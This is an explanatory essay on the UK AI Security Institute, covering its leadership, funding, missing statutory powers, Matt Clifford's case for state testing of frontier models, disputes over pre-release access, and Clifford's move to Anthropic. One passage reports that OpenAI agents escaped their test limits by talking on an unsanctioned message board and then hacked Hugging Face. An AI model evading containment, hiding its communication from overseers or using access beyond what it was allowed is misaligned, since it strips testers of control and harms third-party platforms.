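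The institute's leadership has changed several times. Ilott left in 2025 for a more senior job at DSIT, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, and in November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell, who had been head of safety in the original taskforce. Leung gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer for personal reasons when she became vice-chair. Hogarth was still chair in May 2026, and the Cabinet Office mentioned no change to that post when it announced Leung's appointment in September.

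The institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024. The New York Times put its staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Pay below the senior leaders goes up to £145,000 a year, and many of the staff turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute but gives no time period for the funding. Ministers have also referred to £500 million in the same Budget, but that sum includes funding for cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

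The institute's legal powers have not grown with its budget. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a debate that December, an MP regretted that the government would not introduce an AI bill in that session and called for a stronger statutory remit for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). In June 2026 peers were still discussing what such a bill might contain.

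Ministers have since sounded more open to a law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider regulation requiring testing before deployment if it seemed likely to help, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

At the end of November, in a letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute warned Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the institute's view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

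Burnham made the warning public on 30 November and called for international agreement on independent checks of AI developers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The companies could still decline this help three years after Bletchley.

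## Clifford's case for governments testing frontier AI

In *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, a PoliticsHome article published days before the summit, Clifford explained why he wanted a state testing body. He discussed it again before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, and later in an interview with ChinaTalk. Hogarth and Sunak used much of the same reasoning, so the argument was the government's as much as his.

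### Why companies should not test alone

In Clifford's argument, a developer that spends more money and computing power on a model can expect it to be more capable overall, but cannot predict what it will be able to do in a particular field, such as biology or hacking. Clifford told MPs that existing systems had already surprised their creators. He expected the models of 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times the investment in GPT-4, which he put at $60 million. That would be $600 million to $6 billion. If nobody can predict a model's specific abilities from its budget, the finished model needs testing, preferably before the public can use it.

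Companies could do much of this themselves, and Clifford thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in testing GPT-4 for six months. But he saw two problems with relying on them. They did not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for the gravest national security risks, and they would soon be under more pressure to hurry. He argued that OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 because no other significant company was then offering a chatbot built on a large language model. Next time it would have rivals, and each month of testing would delay the product's release to consumers.

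Clifford concluded that "we can't let the companies building powerful AI mark their own homework". He credited the phrase to Sunak when he spoke to MPs. Hogarth had made the same point in September. Emran Mian, who gave evidence with Clifford, added that evaluation was still a young science and therefore a good use of public research money.

Of these premises, only the need for secret knowledge is a reason for the government in particular to do the testing, so the case for government testing is strongest for weapons and cyber-attacks. Unpredictable abilities are a reason to test models, and commercial pressure is a reason for someone outside the companies to do it, but that could be a university or a non-profit such as METR.

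Commercial pressure has also been less uniform than Clifford expected. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026. By 30 November it had paused the release of its next frontier model, according to an MP's question to the Foreign Office (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). But Anthropic made both decisions itself, and a rival could decide differently.

Clifford had sounded more alarmed in June 2023, while the government was still setting up the taskforce. The IET quotes him telling the broadcaster TalkTV that even the short-term risks were "pretty scary" and that people could use AI "today to create new recipes for bio weapons". Headlines then quoted him as saying that AI could kill many humans within two years. He said the headlines did not reflect his views.

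Even without the headlines, Clifford's remark about bioweapons in June was stronger than what he told MPs in November. He said then that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", and that it was an open question whether one could help plan a biological attack from start to finish. The taskforce had tested models in the meantime, which may have changed his mind, or he may have been more careful in front of a committee. When he made the remark, almost nobody in government could have checked it.

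### Skills or powers

Clifford told ChinaTalk that even a government that only wants to regulate AI needs more state capacity than most countries have. A regulator that cannot examine a model has to accept the company's description of it. But regulators may need new legal powers as well as new skills, and MPs pressed him and Mian on this.

The hearing took place the day after the King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to pass. Ministers had left out the narrow bill on AI that the committee had recommended. Greg Clark, the chair, said "We are already behind" and pointed out that the new American institute would give technical guidance to regulators and that the White House was drafting detailed requirements for federal agencies. The European Union was proceeding with its AI Act. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to report on their algorithms, and it had produced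 six reports in over a year.

Mian answered most of these questions. He said that Britain was moving quickly on frontier safety and that existing regulators could deal with other harms under their own laws. But when Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes disrupting an election, Mian could not tell him. Clark thought it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if AI had changed so much and not one regulator's powers needed adjusting.

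Clifford then said that, outside general-purpose AI, the technology mostly increases the scale of familiar problems. Someone could already doctor a photograph of an MP, and AI makes it easier to produce many such images. Medicines have to be safe whether a person or a machine designs them. He therefore thought regulators needed people and skills more than new powers. He said this was "probably true across the board", though he admitted that he knew nothing about the Electoral Commission. Clark replied that this might be right but was worth checking.

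Clark had the stronger argument in that exchange. DSIT could check what regulators were legally allowed to do, but it decided against a bill before it had finished checking. When comparing Britain with other countries, the two sides were partly talking about different things. The US and the EU were ahead in writing rules for everyday uses of AI, while Britain was ahead in hiring people to test frontier models. Clifford criticised the American and European rules for trying to anticipate every possible harm, even at a two-person company.

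He thought existing powers were enough except for general-purpose AI, where he said the institute could make "a unique contribution". But the institute had no powers over these models either. In June, according to the IET, he had stressed the need for regulation to prevent very powerful systems that people might struggle to control. By November he was defending a voluntary agreement, perhaps because he shared Sunak's view that testing should come before legislation.

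His position on the institute changed little after that. His AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, was mostly about economic growth and wider use of AI. But it also recommended that ministers continue to support and expand the institute's research on evaluation, safety and society's resilience.

### Testers without a model to test

In September 2026 the institute had the staff and money Clifford had wanted for it, but it did not have access to Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to selected American organisations. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never before bypassed the institute. OpenAI did submit its new Astra model to the institute that week.

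Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model. But according to a Politico report cited by Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. An official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies".

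On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for this. He was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 3 December, in the exchange between Reed and Elmore, the government said that the institute was still testing the most capable models before deployment.

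Clifford had warned MPs in 2023 that the companies could withdraw from the testing agreement, but he did not mention that their government might tell them to. A British law would not necessarily have helped in September. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, and a British statute would not cancel a request from the White House. Legal powers would be more useful against a company that wanted British customers but preferred not to be tested.

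### Finding the people

Clifford's account of state capacity is largely about recruitment, which had been his business for twelve years. Few people understand frontier AI well, and a government cannot offer them equity. He told ChinaTalk that the institute had succeeded because its mission was clear and its first recruits were very good, which made it easier to attract others. Recruits could also see how their work would make a difference. He would look for people with a record of getting things done and a high "tolerance for pain", because he thought working in government was a lot like selling to a heavily regulated industry.

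They would also need support from political leaders. In Clifford's experience, government gets things done when its leaders provide clarity, urgency and "real air cover", meaning political backing when officials meet resistance. He acknowledged that he had been "playing on easy mode", with a new organisation, a narrow task and an interested prime minister, and that more talented people than him had left government disillusioned. His method is therefore better suited to founding an institute than to improving the older regulators, which he said also needed new skills.

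When Dawn Butler asked Clifford why he was not joining the institute himself, he replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders".

### Large companies and small ones

Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member of the committee, worried that safety requirements could become so expensive that only big developers could meet them. Clifford called this "a huge risk" and said it was the reason for testing the underlying models. Small firms build products on frontier models that other companies train, and need to know that the developers have made those models safe. After the summit, Clifford wrote in *What does the future of AI look like?* that companies with a narrower focus "should be free to innovate".

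Some critics saw the government's approach as regulatory capture, in which the firms under scrutiny shape the rules in their own favour. Clifford disagreed, because the burden fell on "seven very large corporations". (The agreement covered nine, including the start-up Mistral.) His reply addresses the fear that big companies would use safety rules to shut out small ones. But a government that relies on a few companies for access might also become reluctant to criticise them. The institute has found serious gaps in every leading model it tested, which is evidence against such reluctance, although it shares much of its work only in private.

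MPs also asked whether the government's idea of safety was too narrow. Clifford told Clark that bias was a safety risk. Later in the hearing he listed bias among the questions on which countries still disagreed, and later still he said that whether to call it safety was "semantics".

His argument about secret knowledge is clearer on this point. The intelligence agencies know things about weapons that a company does not, but they have no special knowledge of whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to working-class teenagers, which a university can test. The government's decision in 2025 to drop bias from the institute's work therefore fits this argument better than it fits what he told MPs. The decision left open who would test for bias instead, since companies may also neglect it.

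### What a test can show

Clifford hoped that government testing would lead to common standards for saying "that a model is safe before it is released". That hope is hard to reconcile with his premise that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, because it means nobody can be sure that the list of tests is complete. He told MPs that the work was adversarial, because testers have to imagine what a bad actor might try. Testers can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but if they find none, the ability may be absent or they may have asked in the wrong way.

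Testers can also lose control of the models they are testing. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, by then chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

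The incident involved a developer's own agents, so it is hardly a reason to leave testing to developers. But any government that tests such models must also be able to contain them.

Outsiders' findings also have to reach the people who need them. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. The company removed commercially sensitive passages from the published report and refused to give MPs the full version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

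Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that had asked for the report, replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He requested a confidential copy by 11 December and said the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety. Anthropic had allowed an outside assessment but kept control of who could read the results.

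### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth and Clifford were both technology investors before they joined the government. Hogarth had agreed to give up his conflicting shareholdings, including his stake in Anthropic, and Clifford returned to his firm after the summit.

On 2 September 2026 it became public that Clifford was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quotes his explanation that people everywhere want "real agency" over how their societies use AI, and that Anthropic takes this seriously. The company said his team would maintain "productive relationships with governments in every region". *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the company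 had also said the job would not conflict with his ARIA role.

Onwurah disagreed. In her letter of 4 September for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA invests public money in research, much of which involves AI. Two days later Clifford decided to resign.

McDonald told Onwurah that officials had known about the job since 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and that the company would gain no advantage from what he learned at ARIA. After he resigned, they tightened the terms for a handover period that ran until 6 November. During that period, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald defended the safeguards but asked officials for ways to strengthen the process. He did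 not directly answer Onwurah's question about whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage this way.

*Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out. Clifford said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, and he told the campaigner Tom Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since public criticism can persuade someone to resign without anyone asking them to.

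Darling opposed the move in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026). He argued that Clifford had gained his contacts across government as a champion of British technology and would now use them for an American company that competes with British start-ups. He added that Anthropic had also hired Sunak. He wanted a compulsory cooling-off period for people who leave policymaking to join companies their policies affected. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked ministers whether they would review the rules on such moves.

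None of this makes Clifford's 2023 argument wrong. Anyone can examine its claims about unpredictable models, secret knowledge and competition without trusting him. At the time, he was asking for more scrutiny of Anthropic, among others, and there is no public evidence that he expected to work there. If his proposals served a private interest then, the more obvious one was his firm's, since its main business was AI start-ups, which he wanted to spare from testing.

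Clifford's move to Anthropic matters more for claims that relied on his judgement of the companies, such as when he assured MPs that they had made the testing agreement in good faith. Governments should also take into account that he now speaks to them about AI as an Anthropic executive. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing in the week his appointment became public. Nothing suggests that he was involved in that decision, and the American government's policy is enough to explain it.

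A cooling-off period would make officials less likely to be lenient with a future employer. But it would also make public service less appealing to the few experts Clifford wanted governments to attract, some of whom come from AI companies and may expect to go back.
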